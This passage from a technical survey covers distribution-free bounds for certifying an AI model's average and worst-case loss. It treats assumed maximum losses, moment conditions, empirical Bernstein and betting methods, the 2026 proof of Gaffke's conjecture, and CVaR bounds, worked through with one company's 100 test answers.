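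Markov's inequality justifies this only for a $t$ chosen before the test. Zhu and Duchi (2026) proved in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that the chance of error is still at most $\delta$ when the tester uses whichever $t$ makes the product largest for the observed losses. Wang and Zhao had conjectured this in 2003. With the company's losses, the method rules out every $m$ up to about $0.78, so the company can be 95% confident, in the sense of the guarantee, that its assistant costs more than that per answer on average. This holds whether the worst possible answer costs $100 or $1 trillion.

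Zhu and Duchi suggest that one might want to certify that mean revenue exceeds a threshold, or that mean expenditure stays within a budget. Their test can certify the first but not the second. It can show that mean expenditure is over budget, but failing to show this doesn't certify that expenditure is within budget. Certifying that would take an upper bound.

Once the tester knows $B$, the same test does give an upper bound. Because $B - L$ is never negative, the tester can find a lower bound on its mean and subtract that bound from $B$.

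### The price of a loose maximum

A tester who is unsure of $B$ can choose a larger value, which keeps the certificate true but raises the certified number. Suppose a system's loss is $B$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. The argument that earlier gave the smallest valid bound on a failure rate also shows that no valid method can report less than $B(1-\delta^{1/n})$ after $n$ cases without loss. At 95% confidence this is about $3B/n$.

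| Assumed maximum $B$ | Hoeffding's bound for the company's sample | Least that any valid method can report after 100 answers that cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $15.24 | $2.95 |
| $10,000 | $1,227 | $295 |
| $1,000,000 | $122,390 | $29,513 |

The mean loss in the company's sample is $3 per answer in every row. If the largest possible loss is $1,000,000, the company could truthfully certify that its assistant costs at most $122,390 per answer on average, which would not help anyone decide whether to use it.

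Part of this comes from Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is proportional to $B$ and does not depend on how much the losses vary. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) recommends inequalities that use the variance when it is far below the maximum that $B$ allows. These help when there are enough cases, and Romano and Wolf constructed a valid interval that becomes about as short as the one from the normal approximation as the sample grows. But no method can go below the values in the last column of the table, and a system that almost never fails will usually produce the kind of sample that column covers.

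### Ways to avoid a maximum

The simplest way to get a known maximum is to clip the loss. The tester chooses a cap $c$ before the test and replaces each loss $L$ with $\min(L, c)$. With a cap of $100, the company's losses don't change, and the method with two cut-offs certifies that the mean clipped loss is at most about $8.40.

The certificate then ignores the part of any loss above the cap. The failure that costs $1,000,000 once in 10,000 answers adds $100 to the expected loss but only one cent to the expected clipped loss. Changing the loss function can have a similar effect. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that the logarithmic loss, a common score for predicted probabilities, can be infinite, whereas the Brier score, which uses squared errors, is bounded. The logarithmic loss is infinite when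 a model gives probability zero to something that then happens.

A tester can also certify a quantile without knowing $B$, but the company's bound of $50 on the 95th percentile does not limit how much the worst 5% of answers add to the average loss.

If the tester wants the mean itself, the usual substitute for a maximum is a bound on a moment, which is the average of some power of the loss. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, discuss an inequality by Aminian that leads to a simple formula. If losses are never negative and the tester knows a number $M_2$ with $E[L^2] \le M_2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

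$$E[L] \le \bar L + \sqrt{\frac{2 M_2 \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the company assumes $M_2 = 1{,}000$, in squared dollars. Its bound is then $3 + 7.74$, or $10.74, with no limit on any single loss. The bound is this low mainly because of the assumption. By Markov's inequality, $E[L^2] \le 1{,}000$ means that a loss of $1,000,000 or more has a probability of at most $1{,}000/10^{12}$, or one in a billion. The company's 100 answers provide no evidence that the probability is that low. To allow for one such loss in 10,000 answers, the company would need an $M_2$ of about $10^8$, which would raise its bound to about $2,450.

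Other methods need different moments:

| Source | What the tester must know |
|---|---|
| Eshima and colleagues | A bound on $E[L^p]$ for some $p$ above 1 and at most 2, with $L \ge 0$ |
| Wang and Ramdas | A bound on the variance |
| Derumigny and colleagues | A bound on the kurtosis, $E[(L-\mu)^4]/\sigma^4$ |
| Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada | A bound on $E[\lvert L-\mu\rvert^p]$ for some $p$ above 2 |

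The corollary in Chen's notes means that the test sample alone can't verify a bound on the variance, though Wang and Ramdas (2022) argue in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* that such a bound is more realistic and easier to verify than the stricter assumptions of earlier work. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) describe the resulting difficulty in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*. Statisticians can estimate the mean with small error even for heavy-tailed data, but in general they have no valid way to compute from the data how large the error might be.

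*Can we have it all?* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2025) assumes a bound on the kurtosis of the loss. This condition is attractive because kurtosis has no units, so the tester doesn't have to name a sum of money. But a loss that is a fixed amount with a small probability $p$, and zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of about $1/p$. If the system fails in one case out of 10,000, the kurtosis is nearly 10,000. A tester who assumes a kurtosis of at most 100 has therefore assumed that the system has no such failure. This makes the condition least plausible for systems that are usually harmless but occasionally do great harm, and a certificate would be most useful for those systems.

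Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, make the price of a cautious assumption much smaller. Their exact condition is that every observation has the same mean $\mu$ given the earlier ones, and that

$$E\big[\lvert X_i - \mu\rvert^p \,\big|\, \text{earlier observations}\big] \le M_p,$$

where the tester knows both $p > 2$ and $M_p$. Under this condition their interval is valid at every sample size. For i.i.d. data its width approaches that of the normal approximation with the true standard deviation, so an $M_p$ that is much too large eventually costs almost nothing.

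It can take many observations for these intervals to become narrower than the standard ones. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada tested a version under the stricter assumption that the tails are no heavier than those of a normal curve with a known standard deviation. When the true standard deviation was half the assumed one, their intervals from 1,000 observations were 22% to 24% narrower than the standard ones. With 100 observations, their intervals ranged from 3% narrower to 41% wider across all settings.

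The last way is to prove a maximum loss from the system itself. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, do this for neural networks. They compute a region that is sure to contain the network's weights after training, whatever the training data, then propagate intervals through the network to get lower and upper limits on its loss. If both limits are finite, their difference is a proven range that can replace an assumed one in a statistical bound.

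Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker aim to bound the gap between a network's loss on its training data and its expected loss, averaged over all the training sets that might have been drawn. A tester with a finished network has an easier task, because only that network's loss over all allowed inputs matters. The tester would still need the weights and a loss that can be calculated from the network's output. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also found that their bounds became looser as networks got deeper, and they warn that the method may find no finite range. The method wouldn't help with the company's assistant in any case, because the loss from an answer depends on what the customer does with it.

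### Where a maximum comes from

When a system is scored on accuracy, each output is either right or wrong, so the largest possible loss is $B = 1$ by definition. Any other score on a fixed scale also has a known largest loss, provided the top of the scale represents the worst that can happen.

For measured quantities, $B$ has to come from knowledge of the world. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider a limit reasonable for errors in predicting rain or snow, but possibly not for financial losses. A contract can set a limit. If the company's terms limit its liability to $500 per answer, and the courts uphold them, $B = 500$ for the company's own loss. Its customers could still lose more, so a certificate should state whose losses it covers.

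The largest possible loss is harder to establish for physical harm. A machine that works in a closed cell with one technician can injure at most one person, so the number of people injured has a small, credible maximum. A system that gives medical advice, writes software for other people or acts on the internet is not confined in this way. One output can reach many people, and someone may use it in a way the tester never considered.

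A critic could fairly object that for such systems any $B$ is either a guess or useless. The only indisputable limit on deaths from one output is the number of people alive. With $B$ set to 8 billion, 100 harmless test cases certify an expected toll of at most 236 million deaths per case. A million harmless cases would lower that to about 24,000. Both bounds are correct, but neither is a reason to trust the system. Better statistics can't answer this objection, because the Bahadur–Savage theorem rules out any method that works without knowledge of how large the losses can be.

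The tester can still certify a weaker claim than the expected loss, which is a limit on how often the loss exceeds a given threshold. Each loss either exceeds the threshold or doesn't, so this rate is at most 1 even if the loss itself has no maximum. Suppose the company set a threshold of $100 before its test. None of the 100 answers in the test cost more than that, so the company can certify at 95% confidence that at most 2.95% of answers do.

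It can also combine this rate with a cap and leave the severity of the worst failures as an open quantity. Let $s$ be the average amount by which answers costing more than $100 exceed $100. Then

$$E[L] \le 100\,P(L > 0) + s\,P(L > 100).$$

The upper limits on these probabilities are 0.1128 and 0.0362, each at 97.5% confidence as with the two cut-offs earlier, so the expected loss is at most $11.28 + 0.0362\,s$ dollars. If the company's lawyers believe that $s$ is at most $1,000, they get a bound of about $47. An insurer who thinks $s$ could be as high as $1,000,000 gets a bound of about $36,200 from the same 100 answers.

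## Sharper bounds on the average loss and the proof of Gaffke's conjecture, 2005 to 2026

Once the company has settled on a maximum loss, the bound it can certify depends on the method. On the original scale, where $B = 1$, its sample mean is 0.03 and its best bound so far is 0.084, from Clopper–Pearson limits at two cut-offs. That method suits only loss scales with very few values. Hoeffding's inequality works on any scale but gives 0.152, because its margin has to cover losses with a standard deviation as large as 0.5, while the company's is about 0.14. Newer methods work on any scale and adapt to the losses in the sample. The tightest of them gives the company a bound of 0.070.

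### A margin that depends on the variance

If the tester knew the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the losses, an inequality that Sergei Bernstein introduced in the 1920s would give a better margin than Hoeffding's. In its modern form it states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E[L] \le \bar L + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{B\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The maximum $B$ now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as $1/n$. The tester doesn't know $\sigma$, but in 2009 Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil showed how to replace it with the sample standard deviation $s$. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

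$$\sigma \le s + B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

Giving each inequality half of $\delta$, substituting the second into the first and rounding up slightly yields the empirical Bernstein bound:

$$E[L] \le \bar L + s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

For the company, the three terms are 0.030, 0.038 and 0.087, which add up to a bound of 0.155. This is slightly worse than Hoeffding's bound, because with 100 cases the last term is larger than the reduction gained by using the variance. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the bound is 0.0346 and Hoeffding's is 0.0422. The method therefore helps with large samples but can be useless with small ones. Abraham found that two-sided empirical Bernstein intervals for samples of 5 or 10 cases covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

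### Betting against a candidate mean

Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed a method that does not need a separate step for the variance. To check whether the expected loss could be as high as some candidate $m$, they imagine a gambler who thinks it is lower. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each case, that its loss will fall below $m$:

$$K_0 = 1, \qquad K_i = K_{i-1}\big(1 + \lambda_i (m - L_i)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i \le \frac{1}{B-m}.$$

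The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, may depend on earlier losses but not on $L_i$. The upper limit on $\lambda_i$ ensures that the gambler never goes into debt.

If the expected loss is $m$ or more, each bet has an expected gain of zero or less. The gambler's expected wealth then never exceeds 1, and by Jean Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. At 95% confidence, the tester therefore rejects $m$ when the wealth reaches 20. The certificate is the smallest number above which the tester has rejected every candidate.

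Suppose the gambler bets $\lambda = 0.8$ on each of the company's cases. Against the candidate $m = 0.1$, a harmless answer multiplies the wealth by 1.08, a repairable one by 0.68 and the worst one by 0.28. The final wealth is $1.08^{95} \times 0.68^4 \times 0.28$, or about 90, so the tester rejects 0.1. Against $m = 0.05$, the same bets give a final wealth of only 1.7, so 0.05 remains possible.

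The gambler can bet too little or too much. The largest bet allowed, $1/(B-m)$, gives the best possible certificate after a clean sample. For 100 cases, that certificate is 0.0295, the same as Clopper and Pearson's limit. But with this bet, a single loss of $B$ leaves the gambler with nothing. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use the mean and variance of the losses so far to choose each bet, and bet more when those losses have varied less.

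A rough calculation shows why the variance matters. If the bets are small, each case adds about $\lambda(m-\mu) - \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ to the logarithm of the wealth on average, where $\mu$ is the expected loss. After $n$ cases the total has to reach $\ln(1/\delta)$. The bet that achieves this for the lowest $m$ is $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(n\sigma^2)}$, and that lowest $m$ is

$$m = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

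This is the main term of Bernstein's inequality, without the large correction for not knowing $\sigma$. At 95% confidence, the margin of these betting bounds is $2.45\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, compared with $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the normal approximation, so it is about 49% wider even in very large samples.

Because the bets depend on earlier losses, two testers with the same losses in a different order can get different certificates. The lower bound that Zhu and Duchi proved valid does not depend on the order, because it is equivalent to making the same bet on every case, the best one in hindsight. Applied to $B - L$, it gives the company an upper bound of 0.080.

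### Gaffke's bound

In 2005 the statistician Norbert Gaffke had already proposed a way to get a tighter bound. Gaffke, in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean*, described it as a test for whether the mean of nonnegative data could be at most 1. As a method for certifying losses, it takes four steps:

1. Add $B$ to the list of $n$ losses.
2. Draw $n+1$ random weights that sum to 1, with every possible combination of weights equally likely. (One way is to draw $n+1$ numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their total.)
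3. Average the $n+1$ losses with these weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and report the value that a share $1-\delta$ of the averages does not exceed.

Weights drawn in this way have a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. When several losses are equal, their weights add up, and so do their parameters. The company has 95 losses of 0, four of 0.5 and one of 1, and the added $B$ is a second loss of 1. The total weights $(W_1, W_2, W_3)$ on the values 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore have a Dirichlet(95, 4, 2) distribution, and the random average is $A = 0.5\,W_2 + W_3$.

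The company does not have to simulate $A$. For losses with a few distinct values, Abraham gives an exact formula that mathematicians first derived for spline curves. For the company it becomes

$$P(A > y) = 16(1-y)^{99}(103y - 3) + (1-2y)^{97}\big(49 + 3106y + 85988y^2 + 1108808y^3\big)$$

for $y$ between 0 and 0.5. This probability is 5.15% at $y = 0.0700$ and 4.99% at $y = 0.0704$. It equals 5% at $y = 0.07037$, which is the company's bound. A simulation with 100,000 rounds would typically come within about 0.0002 of this.

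When every loss is either 0 or $B$, the random average has a beta distribution and the method gives exactly Clopper and Pearson's limit, so Gaffke's bound extends theirs to losses of any size. The table compares the methods at 95% confidence. The last column is for a sample of 10,000 cases with losses in the same proportions as in the company's sample.

| Method | The company's 100 cases | 100 cases without loss | 10,000 cases |
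|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.0422 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.155 | 0.087 | 0.0346 |
| Clopper–Pearson at two cut-offs | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.0333 |
| Betting with the best fixed bet | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.0335 |
| Gaffke | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.0324 |
| Normal approximation, without a guarantee | 0.053 | 0 | 0.0323 |

The quantile curve helps to explain the random weights. Suppose the loss distribution is continuous, and let $u_i = F(L_{(i)})$ be the true share of cases with a loss no greater than the $i$th smallest in the sample. A tester who knew these shares would know that a share $u_i - u_{i-1}$ of all cases has losses between $L_{(i-1)}$ and $L_{(i)}$. Counting each of those losses as $L_{(i)}$ gives

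$$E[L] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} (u_i - u_{i-1})\,L_{(i)}, \qquad u_0 = 0,\quad u_{n+1} = 1,\quad L_{(n+1)} = B.$$

The tester doesn't know the shares but knows how they vary from sample to sample. Whatever the loss distribution, they behave like $n$ uniform random numbers in sorted order, and the gaps between such numbers have exactly the Dirichlet distribution of step 2. Gaffke's method replaces the unknown gaps with random ones drawn from that distribution.

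This also shows that Gaffke's bound is never higher than Anderson's. Anderson's band is a set of possible values for the shares that contains the true ones with probability at least $1-\delta$, and his bound is the largest value of the sum over that set. Randomly drawn shares also fall in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they do, the sum is at most Anderson's bound, so the sum's $1-\delta$ quantile, which is Gaffke's bound, is at most Anderson's bound too. Since Anderson's bound is never higher than Hoeffding's, neither is Gaffke's.

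None of this proves that Gaffke's bound is valid. The true shares belong to the same sample as the losses, so an unusually lucky sample has both low losses and unusual shares. The random shares are unrelated to the losses. Anderson avoids this problem by fixing one set of shares before seeing the sample, but the shares that Gaffke's method effectively excludes depend on the losses.

### From conjecture to theorem

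Gaffke conjectured that the test is valid for every sample size. According to *Sharp small-deviation inequalities for sums of independent nonnegative random variables* (Fu, Han and colleagues, 2026), he proved this for two observations, checked it numerically for up to 15, and established how the test behaves in very large samples.

Learned-Miller and Thomas reached the same bound in 2019 using the argument with sorted losses, and conjectured that it holds for every distribution on a bounded range. They proved it for pass-or-fail losses and one related family. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail that the two constructions give the same bound.

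Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller proved in 2021 that a more cautious version is valid. The tester first chooses a ranking of all possible samples, for example by their mean. In each round, the method considers every sample ranked no higher than the observed one and takes the largest average that the random weights give. This restores the connection that the simple version lacks, but the resulting bound is never lower than the simple version's. One bound in their family is never higher than Anderson's.

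The proof of the conjecture itself came on 9 July 2026, in an eight-page paper. Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved the following. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be independent, nonnegative and each with a mean of at most 1. Let $D_0, \dots, D_n$ be the random weights, and define

$$K(x) = P\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n x_i D_i \le 1\Big).$$

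Then $P(K(X) \le \delta) \le \delta$ for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

To get from the theorem to a certificate, the tester sets $X_i = (B - L_i)/(B - m)$ for a candidate $m$. If the expected loss is $m$ or more, each $X_i$ has a mean of at most 1. Since the weights sum to 1, the condition $\sum X_i D_i \le 1$ is the same as

$$D_0 B + \sum_{i=1}^n D_i L_i \ge m.$$

So $K(X)$ is the probability that the random average from step 3 is at least $m$. The test rejects $m$ when this probability is at most $\delta$, so the candidates it doesn't reject go up to the $1-\delta$ quantile of the random average.

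With a single observation, $K(x) = 1/x$ for any $x$ above 1, and the theorem is just Markov's inequality.

For more observations, the first step is a simplification that Gaffke already used. Any nonnegative distribution with a mean of at most 1 is a mixture of simple distributions, each of which takes either one fixed value of at most 1 or two values $a < 1 < b$ with probabilities that make the mean exactly 1. The chance of a false rejection under the mixture is an average of the chances under its parts, so checking the parts is enough.

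Take two observations whose lower value is 0, so that $X_1$ is $b_1$ with probability $1/b_1$ and otherwise 0, and likewise for $X_2$. The test can falsely reject in three ways:

- It rejects only when both values are high. This has probability $1/(b_1 b_2)$, which equals $K(b_1, b_2)$ and is therefore at most $\delta$.
- It rejects whenever $X_1$ is high, whatever $X_2$ is, but not when only $X_2$ is high. This has probability $1/b_1$. Since $K$ never rises when an observation increases, $1/b_1 = K(b_1, 1) \le K(b_1, 0) \le \delta$.
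- It rejects whenever at least one value is high. Here $K(b_i, 0) = 1 - (1 - 1/b_i)^2$, so rejection requires $1 - 1/b_i \ge \sqrt{1-\delta}$ for both. The chance that both values are low is then at least $1-\delta$, which leaves at most $\delta$ for rejection.

Lower values above 0 take more algebra, which Ming and colleagues carry out. But with 100 observations there are $2^{100}$ combinations of high and low values, too many to check one by one. Vlassis and Thomas proved the result for all $n$ at once. Fu and colleagues note that the two-point part of their argument uses a chain distribution, a device familiar from combinatorial optimisation. It is built by drawing a single uniform random number and marking as high every observation whose probability of a high value exceeds that number. Each observation keeps its own probability of being high, but only $n+1$ combinations can occur, and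 the observations that are high in one combination are also high in the next.

Fu and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean. They used the theorem to prove the best-known form of Uriel Feige's 2004 conjecture, which says that a sum of independent nonnegative variables, each with a mean of at most 1, is less than its mean plus 1 with probability at least $1/e$. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro found the initial proof.

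### Cases that differ or depend on one another

The theorem requires the cases to be independent but lets them have different distributions. If they all have the same expected loss, the certificate covers that shared value. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) point out in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* that when the means differ, the theorem's lower bound applies to the largest mean, not their average. Applied to $B - L$, this becomes an upper bound on the smallest expected loss.

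Suppose the company had picked 50 easy questions with an expected loss of 0.01 and 50 hard ones with an expected loss of 0.09. The theorem would guarantee only that the bound is at least 0.01 in 95% of samples, although the average is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality would still give a valid bound on the average. The company could also avoid the problem by drawing all its questions at random from the mixture, which makes the cases i.i.d.

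An extreme example shows that the limitation is real. Suppose 99 cases always have a loss of 1, and the hundredth has a loss of 0 with probability 5.12% and 1 otherwise. The average expected loss is 0.999488. Whenever the hundredth case has a loss of 0, Gaffke's bound is $0.95^{1/100}$, or 0.999487, which is below that average. The bound is therefore false 5.12% of the time instead of at most 5%. The excess is tiny, but it rules out a general guarantee for the average.

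The theorem requires independence. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, who extend Gaffke's method to losses without a known maximum, warn that a condition on each case given the earlier ones does not provide it. Such a condition is enough for the betting bounds with predictable bets. Zhu and Duchi's proof for the best fixed bet requires a stronger condition, on each case given all the others, which still allows some dependence.

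### The same number by a Bayesian route

Snell and Griffiths arrived at Gaffke's formula from a different problem, Bayesian quadrature. Quadrature means finding the area under a curve from its height at a few points, and Bayesian quadrature treats the rest of the curve as uncertain. Their curve is the quantile curve of the loss, and the area under it is the expected loss. The observed losses are heights of this curve at positions the tester does not know.

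They give the gaps between positions the same Dirichlet distribution as in step 2, and they assume the worst possible curve between two observed heights. The area is then the same random average as Gaffke's, with the same $1-\delta$ quantile. They interpret this to mean that, given the company's 100 losses, its expected loss is at most 0.0704 with probability at least 95%.

This argument assumes that the positions keep the same distribution after the tester has seen the losses, which is its weak point. Someone who already knew the loss distribution would know the positions exactly, and someone with partial knowledge would also have reason to revise that distribution. Taking the worst curve between the positions doesn't solve this problem.

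The theorem of Vlassis and Thomas gives a second justification for the same number, without any assumption about the positions. Whatever the loss distribution, the method produces a true bound in at least 95% of samples. This does not make the Bayesian reading correct, but it means that a tester and a regulator who disagree about Bayesian statistics can agree on the certificate.

Other Bayesian intervals have no such guarantee. Abraham tested one that uses a standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, on losses of 0, 0.5 and 1, and for some distributions it never contained the true mean. For example, if a system never causes any loss, the true mean is zero, but the lower end of that interval is always above zero.

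### How tight the bound is

Abraham's comparison used the same grid of 3,321 loss distributions as before, with two-sided intervals at a nominal coverage of 95%. Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the true mean. The table gives the lowest coverage and the average width over the grid.

| Interval | Lowest coverage, $n=5$ | $n=10$ | $n=30$ | Average width, $n=5$ | $n=10$ | $n=30$ |
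|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 99.1% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| Student's $t$ | 6.1% | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 |

Abraham attributes the 94.6% for betting to approximations in the calculation. Gaffke's interval is the narrowest of those that achieve their promised coverage, 17% to 20% narrower than the betting interval. It is only 5% to 7% wider than Student's $t$ interval, the usual textbook choice for small samples, whose coverage can fall far below the promised level.

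The lowest coverage is 6.1% because the grid, which moves in steps of 1/80, includes a system that has a loss in only one case out of 80. Five cases from that system contain no loss with probability $(79/80)^5$, or 93.9%, and the $t$ interval then has no margin, like the normal approximation. A finer grid with rarer failures would push the lowest coverage closer to zero.

For large samples, Ming and colleagues proved that Gaffke's upper bound is

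$$\bar L + \frac{s\,z_{1-\delta}}{\sqrt n}$$

plus a remainder that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the corresponding quantile of the normal curve (1.645 at 95%). This is the bound from the normal approximation. The guarantee therefore costs almost nothing in the long run, provided the losses vary at all. Ming and colleagues also proved that the interval is as tight as possible, to a first approximation, when the tester demands higher confidence as the sample grows. They know of no other interval that achieves this at every rate they considered.

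An earlier interval by Morgane Austern and Lester Mackey also approaches the width of the normal approximation as the sample grows, but it can be much wider than Gaffke's on small samples. In simulations with 100 pass-or-fail cases and a 10% failure rate, Ming and colleagues measured an average width of 0.127 for Gaffke's interval and 0.223 for Austern and Mackey's. For losses clustered tightly around one half, the widths were 0.048 and 0.211. Ming and colleagues computed Austern and Mackey's interval on a coarse grid, which somewhat exaggerates its width.

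Ming and colleagues proved that Gaffke's interval is inadmissible for every sample size of two or more, meaning that another valid method never does worse and sometimes does better. For two observations, they found the best possible improvement of the underlying test, which lowers the probability $K$ by at most 0.052. For three or more, they built a valid 95% interval that is never wider than Gaffke's and is narrower for some samples. They say the improvements make little difference in typical applications.

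Any bound ranks the possible samples by its value on each one. Bissias and Learned-Miller proved that no valid bound with the same ranking as Gaffke's can be tighter on any sample. A tighter bound must therefore rank at least two samples in a different order. They worked with lower bounds, but the argument carries over to upper bounds when $B$ is known.

The bound is now practical to compute. Simulation is enough at ordinary confidence levels, but at very high ones it needs an enormous number of rounds to measure the tail. If the losses take a limited number of values, Abraham's algorithm finds both ends of an interval in less than a millisecond at any sample size. Its error has no proven limit, but in 40,000 random test problems its results agreed with exact references to within $10^{-12}$ of the loss range.

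### A betting method that catches up

Within four months of the proof, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) introduced a betting method that is about as tight as Gaffke's bound and does not need independence. In *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, they started from why earlier betting bounds are too wide.

Markov's inequality is exact only for a gambler who finishes with either nothing or exactly $1/\delta$. Earlier strategies often finish somewhere in between or far above the target, and wealth beyond $1/\delta$ doesn't help to reject the candidate. The new strategy aims to finish at one of the two extremes. For a one-sided certificate, its bet on case $i$ is

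$$\lambda_i = \frac{\psi(\delta K_{i-1})}{\sqrt{(n-i+1)\,\hat v_{i-1}}}, \qquad \psi(p) = \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}{p},$$

up to the usual limit of $1/(B-m)$. Here $\hat v_{i-1}$ is an estimate of the variance from the earlier losses, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal curve. The quantity $\delta K_{i-1}$ is the gambler's wealth as a share of the target. As it approaches 1, $\psi$ falls to 0 and the gambler stops risking the gains. When it is small, $\psi$ is large and the gambler bets boldly. Fewer remaining cases also mean larger bets.

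Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas proved that for i.i.d. losses, the width of the resulting interval approaches that of the normal approximation. In their simulations of 99% intervals, the method was competitive with Gaffke's. The method requires only that each case have the same expected loss given all the earlier ones. For example, suppose the company switches to a noisier but equally fair grader after each bad answer. The spread of each score then depends on earlier answers, so the scores are not independent, but the expected score stays the same.

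A randomised version did better than Gaffke's interval in the same simulations. After the test, the tester draws a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects a candidate if the gambler's wealth has reached $U/\delta$ instead of $1/\delta$. The guarantee still holds, but two testers with identical losses can publish different certificates. A tester who dislikes the result also has an incentive to draw again, which would void the guarantee. A regulator would therefore have good reason to require the version without randomness.

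Zhu and Duchi offer a second test that extends Clopper and Pearson's to nonnegative data of any size. Unlike the best fixed bet, it is as powerful in large samples as a test based on the normal approximation. It remains valid when cases depend on one another, as long as each one satisfies the condition on its mean given all the others.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also adapted their bets to cases drawn without replacement from a fixed pool, such as the questions customers sent last month. Each draw reveals part of the pool, so the margin shrinks faster than for i.i.d. cases. The certificate covers the average loss over that pool. Extending it to next month's questions requires a further assumption.

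## Bounds on the worst cases, 2007 to 2026

Gaffke's method certifies that the assistant's expected loss is at most 0.070, but different systems can have the same expected loss. An assistant with a loss of 0.03 on every answer has the same mean loss as the company's sample of 95 harmless answers and five bad ones. The worst 5% of answers have an average loss of 0.03 for that assistant and 0.6 in the company's sample.

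A bound on the expected loss also bounds the CVaR, because the CVaR is at most $E[L]/(1-\beta)$. For the worst 5%, the company's bound is 0.070/0.05 = 1.4. This is more than the largest possible loss, so the company still knows nothing about its worst cases.

The difference also affects which system a tester prefers. Snell and colleagues tuned software that labels the emotions in online comments. The setting with the lowest certified mean loss had a certified mean of 0.147 and a certified CVaR of 0.700. Choosing the setting with the lowest certified CVaR reduced that CVaR to 0.570 but raised the certified mean to 0.241.

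### Direct bounds on the CVaR

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, bounded the error of the obvious estimate, the CVaR of the sample. Write $\hat C_\beta$ for this estimate. If losses lie between 0 and $B$ and have a continuous distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le \hat C_\beta + B\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{(1-\beta)\,n}}.$$

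The margin resembles Hoeffding's, with $n$ replaced by $(1-\beta)n$, the number of cases in the tail. The company has only five tail cases, and its margin is 2.02. Its losses also take only three values, so they do not meet the continuity condition.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, removed that condition. They did for the CVaR what Anderson had done for the mean. They took the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band, which lowers the observed distribution by the same margin $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ everywhere, and calculated the CVaR of its lower edge:

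$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le B - \frac{1}{1-\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{i}{n}-\varepsilon-\beta\Big)\big(L_{(i+1)}-L_{(i)}\big), \qquad L_{(n+1)}=B.$$

This holds for any $\delta$ up to a half. With $\beta = 0$ it is Anderson's bound.

For the company, $\varepsilon$ is 0.122 and the tail is 0.05 wide, so every term in the sum is zero and the bound is 1. The band allows 12.2% of answers to have the maximum loss, which is enough to fill the worst 5%. The bound would be 1 even if all 100 answers had been harmless. The bound falls below $B$ only if $\varepsilon$ is less than $1-\beta$, which requires at least 600 cases at 95% confidence.

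Thomas and Learned-Miller proved that their lower bound on the CVaR is always tighter than Brown's. Certificates need upper bounds, and for those neither method is always tighter. As the tail narrows, the margin in Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper bound can grow as $1/(1-\beta)$, while Brown's grows as $1/\sqrt{1-\beta}$. At 95% confidence, their bound is always tighter for tails wider than about 7.3% of cases, but Brown's can be tighter for narrower tails. In their experiments, their bound was significantly tighter in most cases.

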